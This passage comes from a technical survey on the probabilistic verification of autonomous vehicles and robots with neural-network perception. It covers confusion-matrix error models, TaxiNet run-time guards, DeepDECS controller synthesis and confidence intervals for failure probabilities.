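The size of this effect depends on the sensor and the object. *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of Badithela's thesis, uses PointPillars, a detector that works from laser scans instead of camera images. Its recall is 90% for obstacles within 10 metres and 69% for those between 31 and 40 metres. For pedestrians, recall stays between 60% and 66% over the same distances, so separate tables for each distance range change little.

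### Labels that match the planner's decisions

The other refinement changes what counts as an error. Suppose five people are waiting together and the detector finds two. An ordinary confusion matrix records three misses. But the car has to stop whether the detector finds two people or five, so none of those misses affects the car's behaviour.

Badithela and colleagues build the confusion matrix from the statements the planner uses to choose an action, instead of from object classes. In their example, the statements are "there is a pedestrian" and "there is an obstacle". Within each distance band, each image has one of four true labels: neither statement holds, only the first, only the second, or both. The detector's output gets a label in the same way, and the matrix counts how often each true label leads to each estimated one. A car mistaken for a rubbish bin no longer counts as an error,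 since both are obstacles to this planner. A planner that treats them differently needs separate statements. The matrix grows quickly as statements are added, because n statements give 2ⁿ labels.

Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 gave the correct label for 22 (27%) of the 81 images that contained pedestrians but no obstacles, compared with 20% of pedestrians counted individually. The computed probability of meeting the requirement also rose. The team describes this as a less conservative analysis, meaning that the original method had penalized the car for harmless misses.

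The new labels can also hide harmful misses. A laser scanner sees in all directions, so one distance band forms a ring around the car. If the detector misses the person in front but finds someone behind, "there is a pedestrian" is still true of the ring, and the matrix records a success. The thesis deals with this by dividing each ring into patches about as wide as a car and applying the labels to each patch. The published counts for PointPillars make it possible to compare the three methods:

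| Distance (m) | Individual pedestrians found | Pedestrian-only rings labelled correctly | Pedestrian-only patches labelled correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | 63.6% | 71.7% | 64.6% |
| 11–20 | 66.2% | 73.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 62.3% | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| 31–40 | 60.2% | 60.1% | 59.2% |

Most of the apparent gain at close range disappears with the smaller patches. At 11–20 metres, the figure falls below the share of individual pedestrians found. So most of the improvement for this detector came from counting detections in the wrong place as correct.

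### From the car's requirement to the detector's

The thesis also runs the calculation in reverse, to find how good the detector must be. For a car that starts d cells from the crossing, with d between 1 and 10, it sets the required probability of correct behaviour with a pedestrian at 0.99(1 − 0.1d). Sampling many confusion matrices gave a straight line that lies below all the sampled results:

satisfaction probability ≥ 1.58 × recall − 0.622

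Combining the two gives a minimum recall of about 1.02 − 0.063d, or 96% at a distance of one cell. The detector needs to recognise other objects only 30% of the time, because mistakes about them rarely make this car stop. A target for overall accuracy would not show this difference. Because the line comes from samples, it does not prove that every possible confusion matrix satisfies the bound.

Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) also derive perception requirements from the planner. They identify the regions of space that a motion planner checks when it searches for a path, and evaluate sensors by their false alarms and misses in those regions.

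### Scoring detectors without a controller

Building a Markov chain requires a particular controller and a finite list of states. Other researchers have looked for detector scores that predict safety without either. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* tested 16 detectors in simulated driving and found that the nuScenes detection score tracked driving performance better than the widely used average precision.

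Most such detectors draw a box around each object, and the direction of an error matters. A box placed too close makes the car brake early, while one placed too far away may make it brake too late. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) score detectors on whether the predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car and is no further away. In their earlier simulations, the strength of correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for the nuScenes score, and 0.925 for the nuScenes score combined with their own. They also trained a driving system called SparseDrive to put more weight on the near side of each object, which cut its collision rate by nearly 30%.

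False alarms and misses have different effects on driving, and *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures them separately. For a false alarm, the team adds up the speed the car would lose by braking for it. For a miss, they calculate the hardest braking needed to avoid a collision. One phantom object that lasted 19 seconds would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second in total, although the braking needed at any moment was moderate. Across two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the team's thresholds for concern. The team recommends using the measures to find important errors in recorded data, but warns that they cannot replace closed-loop testing.

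The same perception error can have different consequences in different states. In the probabilistic model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), missing a hazard on entering a fast-braking state led to serious accidents, while the misses tested in other braking states led only to minor ones. A detector score has to include some assumption about these differences, whereas a Markov chain calculates them from the controller, provided that the model of the car is right.

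### What the pedestrian model leaves out

The car in these studies knows where the crossing is, and the pedestrian never moves. The model draws a new label at every step, regardless of the previous one, and the figure of 0.0895 depends heavily on this assumption. If the classifier gave the same pedestrian the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop with probability 10/15, or 0.67. The model also omits tracking, the software that carries a detection over from one image to the next and could correct a brief miss.

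Another weakness is that Badithela and colleagues (2023) ignored detections that matched no annotated object. Their table for YOLOv3 therefore contains no false alarms for empty scenes, and it cannot show whether the conflict between high recall and avoiding unnecessary stops is large for a real detector. In the thesis, which includes false alarms, PointPillars produced 369 pedestrian detections within 10 metres where there was nothing, compared with 1,849 correct ones.

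All three studies also fill each cell of the matrix with a single estimate, a ratio of counts as in the taxiing study, and make no allowance for error in the data. Some of the counts are very small. Only 20 of the YOLOv3 images showed both a pedestrian and an obstacle within 10 metres, and the detector never reported both in them, so the model gives that correct answer a probability of zero. The output is one satisfaction probability for each starting state, with no estimate of how much it might change if the team had recorded other streets.

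## Run-time guards and controllers designed around the error model

In the taxiing and pedestrian models, the controller acts on every network output, however unreliable. The run-time guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to the taxiing system rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. A related method, DeepDECS, passes the result of each check to the controller and searches for the controller that uses these results best.

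### Mining rules from the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called Prophecy to look for warning signs inside TaxiNet. They could not use the standard checks of a network's answer on a single input, such as the small-disturbance tests that neural network verifiers run, partly because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of classes and partly because they had no access to its training data.

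They ran TaxiNet on the 5,554 labelled images set aside for this purpose and recorded the values of the 160 neurons in its three dense layers. They marked an image as bad if the network was wrong by more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. Then they trained a decision tree to separate bad images from good ones by comparing one neuron's value at a time with a threshold. Each path through the tree that led only to bad images became a rule. One rule has eight conditions, including that the value of neuron 50 in the second dense layer is at most 3.31. The rule covers 755 of the 5,554 images, all of them bad.

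The guard keeps the rules that cover many images and rejects any image that satisfies one of them. Checking the rules takes little extra time, because the network computes the neuron values anyway. Unlike α, the guard requires access to the network's internals.

On the 11,108 test images, the guard rejected 1,983 and passed 9,125:

| | All images | Images that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m |
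| Average heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° |
| Position in the correct bin | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Heading in the correct bin | 69.99% | 76% |

The gains are modest because the guard also rejects many usable estimates. Subtracting the counts shows that the network had chosen the correct heading bin for 840 of the 1,983 rejected images. Some of those estimates may still have been more than 5 degrees out, but the controller would have received the correct bin.

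The guard's rejections were much more accurate for some headings than for others. It rejected 376 images of an aircraft pointing right, and the heading estimate was in the wrong bin for 367 of them. It also rejected 110 images of an aircraft pointing left, but the estimate was wrong for only 2 of those.

### Splitting the error model

With a guard, the analyst needs two quantities in place of the original α. One is the probability that an image passes:

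β = 9,125 / 11,108 = 0.821

The other is a new error model, built from a confusion matrix that counts only the images that pass:

α_pass(s)(ŝ) = the probability that the network outputs ŝ, given true state s and an image that passes

If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row it aborts, meaning it stops operating and, according to Păsăreanu and colleagues, hands control to a fail-safe mechanism such as the pilot. In the Markov chain, each image passes with probability 0.821 and fails with probability 0.179, whatever the state of the aircraft. Once an image passes, the chain draws the position and heading estimates from α_pass. The controller and the movement rules stay the same.

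### The first two steps with the guard

In the two-step calculation, the unguarded aircraft had a 0.0098 probability of breaking the heading limit. Nearly all of that probability came from two mistaken right turns in a row, so the probabilities of those turns are the ones to recalculate. The published counts for the centre position do not add up to their stated total, so the figures below use the probabilities in the team's code.

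For an aircraft on the line with a straight heading, the guarded network estimates "centre" with probability 0.909 and "left" with probability 0.010. It estimates the heading as "pointing left" with probability 0.250 and as "straight" with probability 0.727. The controller turns right if the estimate is "centre, pointing left", or if the position is "left" and the heading is either of these two. The probability of a mistaken right turn is therefore

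0.909 × 0.250 + 0.010 × (0.250 + 0.727) = 0.237

The aircraft is now right of the line and pointing right. The network estimates its position as "centre" with probability 0.369 and as "left" with probability 0.001, and its heading as "pointing left" with probability 0.048 and as "straight" with probability 0.320. The probability of a second right turn is

0.369 × 0.048 + 0.001 × (0.048 + 0.320) = 0.0181

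| | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First mistaken right turn | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| Second right turn, given the first | 0.0368 | 0.0181 |
| Breaks the heading limit within two steps | 0.0098 | 0.0043 |

The corresponding failure on the left now has zero probability, because the guard rejected all four images in which the network had mistaken a position left of the line for one on the right.

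The guard raised heading accuracy by only six percentage points but cut the risk by more than half. Most of the reduction comes from one cell of the confusion matrix, where the network classified an aircraft pointing right as "pointing left". Without the guard, the network made this error on 211 images. The guard rejected 135 of them, which lowered the probability of the error from 0.107 to 0.048.

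The guard also made one part of the error model worse. For an aircraft right of the line, the share of correct position estimates fell from 65.8% to 62.8%, because 353 of the 407 rejected images had correct position estimates. The guard probably rejected many of these for errors in heading. A mistaken "centre" estimate therefore became slightly more likely in the state where it can lead to a second right turn, but the improvement in heading estimates outweighed this.

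The benefit continues over longer horizons. Extending the hand calculation to 29 moves gives these results:

| Within 29 moves | Without guard | With guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Breaks the heading limit | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Either failure | 0.47 | 0.27 |

### Retries, aborts and a single β

A control step now needs 1/0.821 = 1.22 photographs on average. The probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million per step and roughly one in a million over 30 steps. This assumes that the photographs are independent, which is doubtful for pictures taken moments apart from the same place.

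The low abort probability also depends on allowing ten readings. If the system aborted after three rejections, the abort probability would be 0.0057 per step and about 16% over 30 steps. The model does not include what happens after an abort, so a handover to the pilot counts as neither a success nor a failure.

In the model, retries take no time, so the step counter does not advance and the aircraft does not move while the system takes another photograph. A real aircraft would keep rolling with its last steering command and might travel some distance during ten readings.

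Using one β for every state hides where these delays occur. The guard passes 94.8% of images of an aircraft pointing left, but only 78.7% of those with a straight heading and 80.9% of those pointing right. With separate pass rates, the probability of ten rejections would be negligible for an aircraft pointing left, but about 2 in 10 million for one with a straight heading, almost six times the figure from the single β.

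Using one β for every state barely affects the two failure probabilities in the published model. Almost every step ends with an image that passes, and the estimate then comes from α_pass, so β matters only for aborts. The simplification would matter more in a model where the aircraft moved between readings, since an aircraft with a straight heading would more often have to wait for a new command. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate β for each state would be more precise.

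### Giving the controller the result of the check

Rejecting an image throws away information. If the network reports an obstacle but the check fails, braking may still be the best response. DeepDECS therefore lets the controller use every answer the network gives, along with the results of the checks on it. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues introduced the method in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022). *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024) gives a fuller account.

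With n checks, each of which passes or fails, there are 2ⁿ possible results. The method sorts the test data by result and builds one confusion matrix C_v for each result v. The error model becomes

p(ŝ, v | s) = C_v(s, ŝ) / (the number of test inputs with true class s)

This is the probability that the network outputs ŝ and the checks give result v. It contains the pass rate for each class, so the method needs no separate β.

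The engineer also supplies a Markov chain of the system under perfect perception, and a software tool adds the error model to it. In this larger chain, the true state determines what happens, but the controller's choice can depend only on ŝ, v and whatever information about the system is directly available. The probabilities of the controller's choices are unknowns, and synthesis finds values for them that satisfy the safety limits and give a good balance between the remaining goals.

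Those goals usually conflict, so there is rarely a single best controller. The method looks for Pareto-optimal controllers, which no other controller can beat on one goal without doing worse on another. For a small problem, a program can use PRISM to evaluate each combination in a grid of values. A genetic algorithm handles larger problems by repeatedly varying and recombining the best controllers found so far.

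### A robot that decides when to wait

In the first case study, a mobile robot travels between waypoints. At each one, another robot is nearby with probability 0.8, and if so, the two are on a collision course with probability 0.25. A network predicts "collision" or "clear", and the controller chooses whether to go or to wait and look again. Travelling to the next waypoint takes 9.95 time units, a wait adds 5 and a collision adds 2.57. The journey must be free of collisions with probability at least 0.9. The controller should also make collisions rare and the journey short.

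The network's inputs are not images but five numbers giving the other robot's relative position, speed, angle and rate of turn. The method needs only the network's confusion matrices, so the same calculation would apply to a network that processes camera images.

One check passes if the network assigns a probability of at least 0.8 to its answer, after an adjustment that makes these probabilities more realistic. Calinescu and colleagues publish the counts for 49,000 test inputs:

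| True class | Check | Network says "collision" | Network says "clear" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision course | passes | 2,302 | 180 |
| Collision course | fails | 2,786 | 353 |
| No collision course | passes | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| No collision course | fails | 8,447 | 8,571 |

Combined with the 0.25 probability of a collision course, these counts imply that a "clear" answer leaves a 1.8% chance of a collision course if the check passes and a 9.6% chance if it fails. After a "collision" answer, the chance is 82% if the check passes and 46% if it fails.

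The effect on the controller follows by hand. On each look, the robot either leaves safely, leaves on a collision course or waits. The collision-free probability is the chance of leaving safely divided by the chance of leaving at all. For one stretch between waypoints, three controllers compare as follows:

| When another robot is nearby, the controller goes | Collision-free | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
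| On every "clear" | 0.972 | 12.3 |
| On "clear" only if the check passes | 0.988 | 14.0 |
| On one "clear" in five, chosen at random | 0.987 | 21.8 |

The last two are almost equally safe, but the controller without the check takes more than 50% longer. It cannot distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones, so most of its extra waiting is wasted.

Calinescu and colleagues varied each waiting probability in steps of 0.1. With one check there are four such probabilities, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 combinations. They also tried a robustness check, which passes if no change to the input within a distance of 0.05 could alter the network's answer. Synthesis took less than an hour on a laptop for every combination of checks.

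### A car that alerts its driver

In the second case study, a car drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, from measurements such as eye movement, heart rate and the car's position in its lane. The data came from people in a driving simulator. Every four seconds, the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, sound and vibration alerts.

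Each check on a semi-attentive driver adds 1 to a risk score, and each check on an inattentive driver adds 4. Alerts add to a nuisance score, which rises faster if the driver was already attentive. All three alerts together add 20 points for an attentive driver and 6 for any other. Over a 45-minute trip, the expected risk score must not exceed 100 and the expected nuisance score must not exceed 6,000. A driver who was inattentive for 100 seconds would reach the risk limit.

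Here the team used a genetic algorithm, which ran for five hours on five processors. They compared the results by measuring how far the available trade-offs lay from those of a controller with perfect perception, so a smaller distance is better. The figures come from the 2022 version, and the two columns use different units.

| Checks used | Robot | Driver alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 300.16 |
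| Confidence | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| Robustness | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| Both | 0.11 | 40.78 |

One check provides most of the benefit of using both. In both studies, every input that passed the robustness check also passed the confidence check, so the two checks sorted inputs into three groups instead of four. Running both on a driver prediction took about 110 milliseconds, which is short compared with the four seconds between decisions.

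The team also synthesised controllers assuming that the network is always right. These controllers' predicted results differed considerably from their actual results. In the driver study, none of the predictions met both limits.

### Optimising against estimated probabilities

Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check cannot make the best available controller worse, because a controller can always ignore the result. The proof assumes the probabilities are known, but in practice they are estimates, and each extra check splits the same test data among more confusion matrices.

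Choosing the controller with the lowest estimated risk also tends to favour controllers whose risk the data understate, because some estimates are low by chance. Suppose ten controllers each have a true failure probability of 0.10, and the analyst estimates each one from a separate set of 100 trials. The lowest estimate will be about 0.05 on average. Real candidates share one set of confusion matrices, so their estimation errors are not independent and the size of the bias will differ, but its direction will be the same.

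Cells with a count of zero are especially risky. TaxiNet's table has a zero for left headings classified as "pointing right", so a synthesis program would treat that classification as proof that the aircraft was not pointing left. It could then choose a sharp left turn with no computed risk of exceeding the limit on the left. The hand-written taxiing controller was not fitted to the table, so it was not especially likely to rely on such zeros.

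Chance errors in the table seem to matter little for the robot. Calinescu and colleagues ran the synthesised controllers in their simulator for 100 journeys at each of three lengths. The gap between predicted and measured results shrank quickly as journeys grew from 100 to 10,000 waypoints. If the optimiser had relied heavily on chance errors, a gap would have remained on the longest journeys. However, the same simulator had produced the training and test data, so this experiment could not reveal errors caused by a change in conditions.

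In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, Fan and Lin (2025) examined such a change in a similar robot model. Their initial network missed 10 of 210 collision courses. The synthesised controller went whenever the network reported "clear" and waited whenever it reported "collision", which gave a computed collision-free probability of 93.51%. They then replaced the confusion matrix with one in which the network missed 1,200 of 1,300 collision courses, and the probability for the same controller fell to 78.78%. The round counts suggest that the second matrix was made up for illustration rather than measured.

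The model reproduces both published percentages exactly if it still counts a collision when a robot on a collision course has waited, looked again and found the other robot gone. Correcting this apparent error gives 98.7% and 79.1% from the same matrices, a larger fall than the published one. A robot that ignored the network and never waited would have a collision-free probability of 80%. The optimised controller does slightly worse than that after the change because a "clear" answer then signals a higher risk than a "collision" answer.

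Fan and Lin also simulated about 150,000 movements with a network trained on a very narrow range of situations. When the other robot could appear anywhere in the full range, the system was collision-free 78.6% of the time. Replacing the network with random guesses raised this to 81.2%, even though the network was right more often. The guessing robot took longer, 14.3 time units against 11.8, which suggests it was safer mainly because it waited more.

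One approach is to monitor the network's recent accuracy and, when it drops, retrain the network, count its errors again and synthesise a new controller. This raised the collision-free share to 90.5% with almost no increase in travel time. The method needs the true answer soon after each prediction, which is always available in a simulator but may not be on the road.

*Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control* (2019) describes a way to find such weaknesses before deployment. A program searches for simulated runs in which the synthesised controller breaks the safety requirement. The method uses these failures to improve a simple model of the perception system, synthesises a new controller and repeats the search. In simulated lane keeping and automatic braking, this produced controllers that stayed safe despite perception failures. The search concentrates on errors that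 the current controller handles badly, which may be rare or absent in a fixed set of test images. But a search that finds no failure does not give a failure probability, so the analyst still needs an error model estimated from representative data.

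## Finite test data: from single probabilities to intervals

The error models described so far put a single probability in each cell. TaxiNet classified 211 of 1,972 right-pointing headings as "pointing left", so the taxiing chain gives that error a probability of 0.107. Another 1,972 photographs from the same source would almost certainly give a different count, and therefore a different failure probability. To account for this, each probability can be replaced with an interval, and the intervals carried through to the result. The tool FACT carries them through by deriving a formula for the failure probability, while an interval MDP uses the worst case at every step.

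### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose that an error has a true rate p and that the N test images are independent. The number of errors n then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every p that is reasonably compatible with the observed n. For a 95% interval, the ends are set as follows:

- At the upper end, a count of n or fewer would occur with probability 2.5%.
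- At the lower end, a count of n or more would occur with probability 2.5%.

Software finds both ends from the beta distribution. Write ε for the error level, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval, and B⁻¹(t; a, b) for the point below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability t. The interval runs from

B⁻¹(ε/2; n, N − n + 1) to B⁻¹(1 − ε/2; n + 1, N − n)

and the lower end is 0 if n = 0. The 95% is the confidence level. If a team collected new data many times and computed an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, chose this method because its coverage never falls below the stated level. Here are the intervals for five cells of the TaxiNet tables:

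| True class | Estimate | Count | Single value | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre | Centre | 3,440 of 4,084 | 0.842 | 0.831 to 0.853 |
| Far left | Centre | 152 of 398 | 0.382 | 0.334 to 0.432 |
| Pointing right | Pointing left | 211 of 1,972 | 0.107 | 0.094 to 0.121 |
| Left of centre | Right of centre | 4 of 2,693 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 to 0.0038 |
| Pointing left | Pointing right | 0 of 2,101 | 0 | 0 to 0.0018 |

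The far-left interval is more than four times as wide as the centre interval, mostly because it is based on a tenth as many images. For the rare confusion of left with right, the interval's upper end is more than nine times its lower end.

The choice of method matters most for rare errors. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found that most earlier tools for learning Markov models from samples used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin for rare and common events. With 2,101 images and 95% confidence, that margin is 0.030. For an error that never occurs in those images, Hoeffding's upper limit is therefore 17 times the Clopper-Pearson limit. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined better intervals with knowledge of the model's structure, which reduced the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude.

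The earlier three-state example shows how uncertainty in the error rates affects a failure probability. If the network errs with probability c at the centre and e near the edge, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within three steps with probability c·e·(2 − c). With c = 0.1 and e = 0.2, this is 0.038. Suppose these rates came from 100 images of each state, with 10 errors at the centre and 20 near the edge. The 95% intervals are then 0.049 to 0.176 for c and 0.127 to 0.292 for e, and the failure probability could be from 0.012 to 0.094. With 1,000 images of each state and the same error rates, it would lie between 0.028 and 0.051.

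These intervals account only for random sampling error. They describe the average rate over a bin, although the rate may vary within it, and they are too narrow if many of the images are neighbouring frames. They also do not apply to images from a new environment.

### Errors that never appeared in the test data

TaxiNet never classified a left-pointing heading as "pointing right" in 2,101 images. If the true rate of this error is p, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)²¹⁰¹. This falls to 2.5% when p = 0.00175, the upper limit in the table. The data are therefore compatible with about one such error in 570 images. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, a team would need about 36,900 images of left-pointing headings without any such errors.

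In the taxiing model, this error can cause a second left turn in a row. The original table gives this event a probability of 0.00004, but an error rate of 0.00175 raises it to 0.0011, about 27 times as high. The total probability of breaking the heading limit within two moves rises only from 0.0098 to 0.0099, because almost all failures come from right turns. But if retraining removed the errors behind those right turns, failures on the left would make up much more of the remaining risk, and the data provide little information about how common they are.

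### Making all the intervals hold at once

A failure probability depends on many table cells, and the calculation is sound only if every cell's interval contains its true rate. TaxiNet's two tables have 34 cells in total. If each interval has at most a 5% chance of missing its true rate, at most 1.7 intervals will miss on average.

The union bound fixes this. The probability that at least one interval misses is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities of missing. If each of the 34 intervals has an error level of 0.05/34 = 0.00147, then

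P(at least one misses) ≤ 34 × 0.00147 = 0.05

and all 34 contain their true rates with at least 95% confidence. The bound does not require the intervals to be independent. That is useful here because the cells of a row must add up to 1, so an error in one cell implies an error in another.

The correction widens the intervals surprisingly little. For 211 errors in 1,972 images, the interval widens from 0.094–0.121 to 0.086–0.131. For the error that was never observed, the upper limit nearly doubles, from 0.0018 to 0.0034, although the error level is 34 times smaller, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals.

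The number of intervals depends on the number of unknown probabilities, not on the size of the final model. If every transition is unknown, there can be as many intervals as the number of states squared times the number of actions, the factor that appears in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025). In the taxiing chain, the controller and movement rules are fixed, so the same 34 probabilities are unknown for any horizon.

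Splitting a model into separate parts also reduces the number of intervals. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses this to give each interval a larger share of the permitted error. For TaxiNet, one table of position-heading pairs would have 225 cells instead of 34. The union bound over more cells would raise the upper limit for an unseen error by about a quarter, but having fewer images in each row would raise it more. If the 398 far-left images were spread evenly over three headings, the limit would rise from 1.8% to 6.6%. The separate tables give narrower intervals, but the model built from them wrongly assumes that errors in position and heading are independent.

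It is easy to correct for too few intervals. The algorithm in Peper and colleagues' paper divides the error level by the number of possible estimates in a row, but not by the number of rows. Their mountain-car study, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, has 11 possible estimates and 1,008 states. At an error level of 0.05, each row of intervals holds with 95% confidence, but on average up to 50 of the 1,008 rows could contain an interval that misses the true probability. Covering the whole model with 95% confidence requires dividing the error level by 11 × 1,008 = 11,088. With 100 images per state, this would raise the upper limit on the probability of an unseen estimate from 6% to 12%.

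### FACT: a formula for the failure probability

FACT, short for "formal verification with confidence intervals", leaves the unknown probabilities as symbols. In the two-step taxiing calculation, for example, the main route to failure is two mistaken right turns in a row, and its probability depends on only four cells of the error model. Dividing an error level of 0.05 equally among four Clopper-Pearson intervals gives each a confidence level of 98.75%.

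| Symbol | True class | Estimate | Single value | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w | Centre | Centre | 0.842 | 0.828 to 0.856 |
| x | Straight | Pointing left | 0.304 | 0.290 to 0.318 |
| y | Right of centre | Centre | 0.339 | 0.318 to 0.360 |
| z | Pointing right | Pointing left | 0.107 | 0.090 to 0.126 |

The probability of the route is w·x·y·z, or 0.0093 with the single values. With 95% confidence, it lies between 0.0069, when all four symbols are at their lower ends, and 0.0123, when all are at their upper ends, so the true figure could be a quarter lower or a third higher than the single estimate. If the same error level had to cover all 34 cells, the interval would widen to 0.0064 to 0.0132.

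The full formula is a sum of many such products, and a symbol may raise one term and lower another, so it is not enough to try all the upper ends together and all the lower ends together. In *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015) therefore first use a model checker to derive the formula, a task called parametric model checking. An optimisation program then finds its smallest and largest values, subject to the intervals and to the rule that each row adds up to 1.

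FACT computes the intervals within a row using a method designed for several outcomes at once, rather than Clopper-Pearson. It treats different rows as independent and multiplies their confidence levels, so two rows at 97.5% each give a combined level of about 95%.

The rows need not have equal confidence levels. If the result depends strongly on one row, a lower confidence level for that row and higher levels for the others can narrow the final interval. The FACT tool can search for a good split by making random adjustments and keeping the best result. *FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) reports that this narrowed intervals by up to 14%. The search also weakens the guarantee slightly, because the proof covers a split fixed in advance, but the search uses the data to choose the split.

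In an example from the 2015 paper, a web application must handle at least 2% of requests without using two of its servers. The first 95% interval was 0.0195 to 0.0461, which includes 0.02, so it was unclear whether the application met the requirement. After the search, the interval was 0.0208 to 0.0449, with its lower end just above 0.02.

The search appears to have been unnecessary. The printed formula multiplies the margin by a normal quantile, here 2.24, but the published numbers match multiplication by its square, 5.0. The printed formula gives a first interval of 0.026 to 0.038, which is entirely above 2%. The error makes the published intervals too wide, which is safe but needlessly conservative. It is unclear from the papers whether the software contains the same error.

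### How far FACT got on the taxiing model

Păsăreanu and colleagues could compute intervals only up to a horizon setting of 4 within a two-hour time limit. This setting covers three moves, compared with 29 for the single-value calculation with PRISM.

The main obstacle is that the optimisation program must search for the extremes of a large and complicated formula. Each move multiplies in another position probability and another heading probability, so a term can contain 58 factors after 29 moves.

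To get results for even three moves, the team had to remove the nine table cells with a count of zero from the model. With those cells included, FACT produced results only for the heading limit in the unguarded system, and only up to two moves. In an example that ran both ways, FACT took 140.7 seconds with the cells and 5.8 seconds without them. The two sets of intervals were very similar, as the earlier calculation for left turns would suggest. But a comparison over two moves cannot show that omitting the cells has little effect over more moves, or in the guarded system, where FACT produced no results with them included.

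FACT also had trouble with very small probabilities. A 99% interval should be wider than a 95% interval from the same data, but the intervals for the probability that the guarded system aborts, around one in a million, did not always widen as the confidence level rose. The team suspected the optimisation software and pointed out that the intervals may still be valid, since those at the lower levels may be wider than necessary. The problem would be awkward for developers of safety-critical systems even so, because a good system produces small probabilities.

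The team tried fPMC, a newer tool that was meant to handle larger formulas, but found it too immature for their models in 2023. Interval MDPs have since reached much longer horizons by avoiding the formula. Peper and colleagues used PRISM on a laptop to check two such models, one with about 16,000 transitions over 100 steps and one with about 23,000 over 200 steps. Building the models took two and five minutes, respectively. These systems differ from TaxiNet, so the comparison of horizons is rough.

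### Worst-case value iteration

In the worst-case analysis of an interval MDP, an imaginary adversary picks each transition probability from its interval, and the probabilities for each action must add up to 1. The failure recursion from the Markov chain becomes

x_k(s) = the largest value, over all allowed actions and probabilities p, of the sum over s′ of p(s′) · x_{k−1}(s′)

Finding the largest failure probability doesn't require a general optimisation program. Suppose a state has three possible successors, from which the probability of failure is 0, 0.1 and 1. Setting each transition probability to the lower end of its interval uses 0.76 and leaves 0.24 to distribute. The worst case gives as much of this as the interval allows to the most dangerous successor, then to the next most dangerous. The best case starts with the safest.

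| Failure probability from successor | Interval | Lower end | Worst case | Best case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The worst-case failure probability is 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.085, and the best-case probability is 0.19 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.029. The program repeats the worst-case calculation for every state and every step, using the values from one step as the successor values in the next. A separate pass with the best-case rule gives the lower bound.

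The computation in each round grows with the number of transitions, and each extra step adds only one round. The method can therefore handle hundreds of steps, whereas FACT could handle three.

### A fixed rate or a new choice at every visit

An interval MDP allows for more than an unknown fixed error rate, because its adversary can choose one rate when the aircraft first visits a state and another when it returns. A real network with a fixed distribution of images has one true rate, even if nobody knows it.

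Suppose failure requires a wrong estimate at one step and a correct one at the next, and the error rate lies between 0.1 and 0.3. With one fixed rate p, the probability of failure is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. An adversary that can choose a new rate at each step can use 0.3 at the first and 0.1 at the second, which gives a probability of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

Calinescu and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and others that the two readings give the same bounds for the probability of ever reaching a given state. With no limit on the number of steps, the same choice of probabilities is worst on every visit to a state, so the adversary gains nothing by changing it. This equality relies on each state having its own set of unknown probabilities.

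Neither condition holds in the taxiing model. Its horizon is limited, so the worst choice can depend on how many steps remain. It also uses the same heading row at all five positions. On the line, estimating a straight heading as "pointing left" causes a mistaken right turn. To the left of the line, the same error can bring the aircraft back to the line. An interval MDP lets the adversary use a high rate for this error in one position and a low rate in the other, although both rates come from the same row of the table.

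FACT avoids this problem because a symbol has the same value wherever it appears in the formula. *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) describes a compromise that combines transitions depending on the same unknown before converting the chain to intervals. This leaves fewer places where the unknown can wrongly take different values.

The extra pessimism is useful if the error rate changes during a run. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a run-time filter that blocks unsafe actions and use TaxiNet as one of their test cases. They let the error rate take a new value within its interval at each step so that the filter's guarantee covers such changes. This also makes the filter faster, because it doesn't have to track the whole history. The guarantee fails if the rate leaves its interval.

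### Two probabilities in one guarantee

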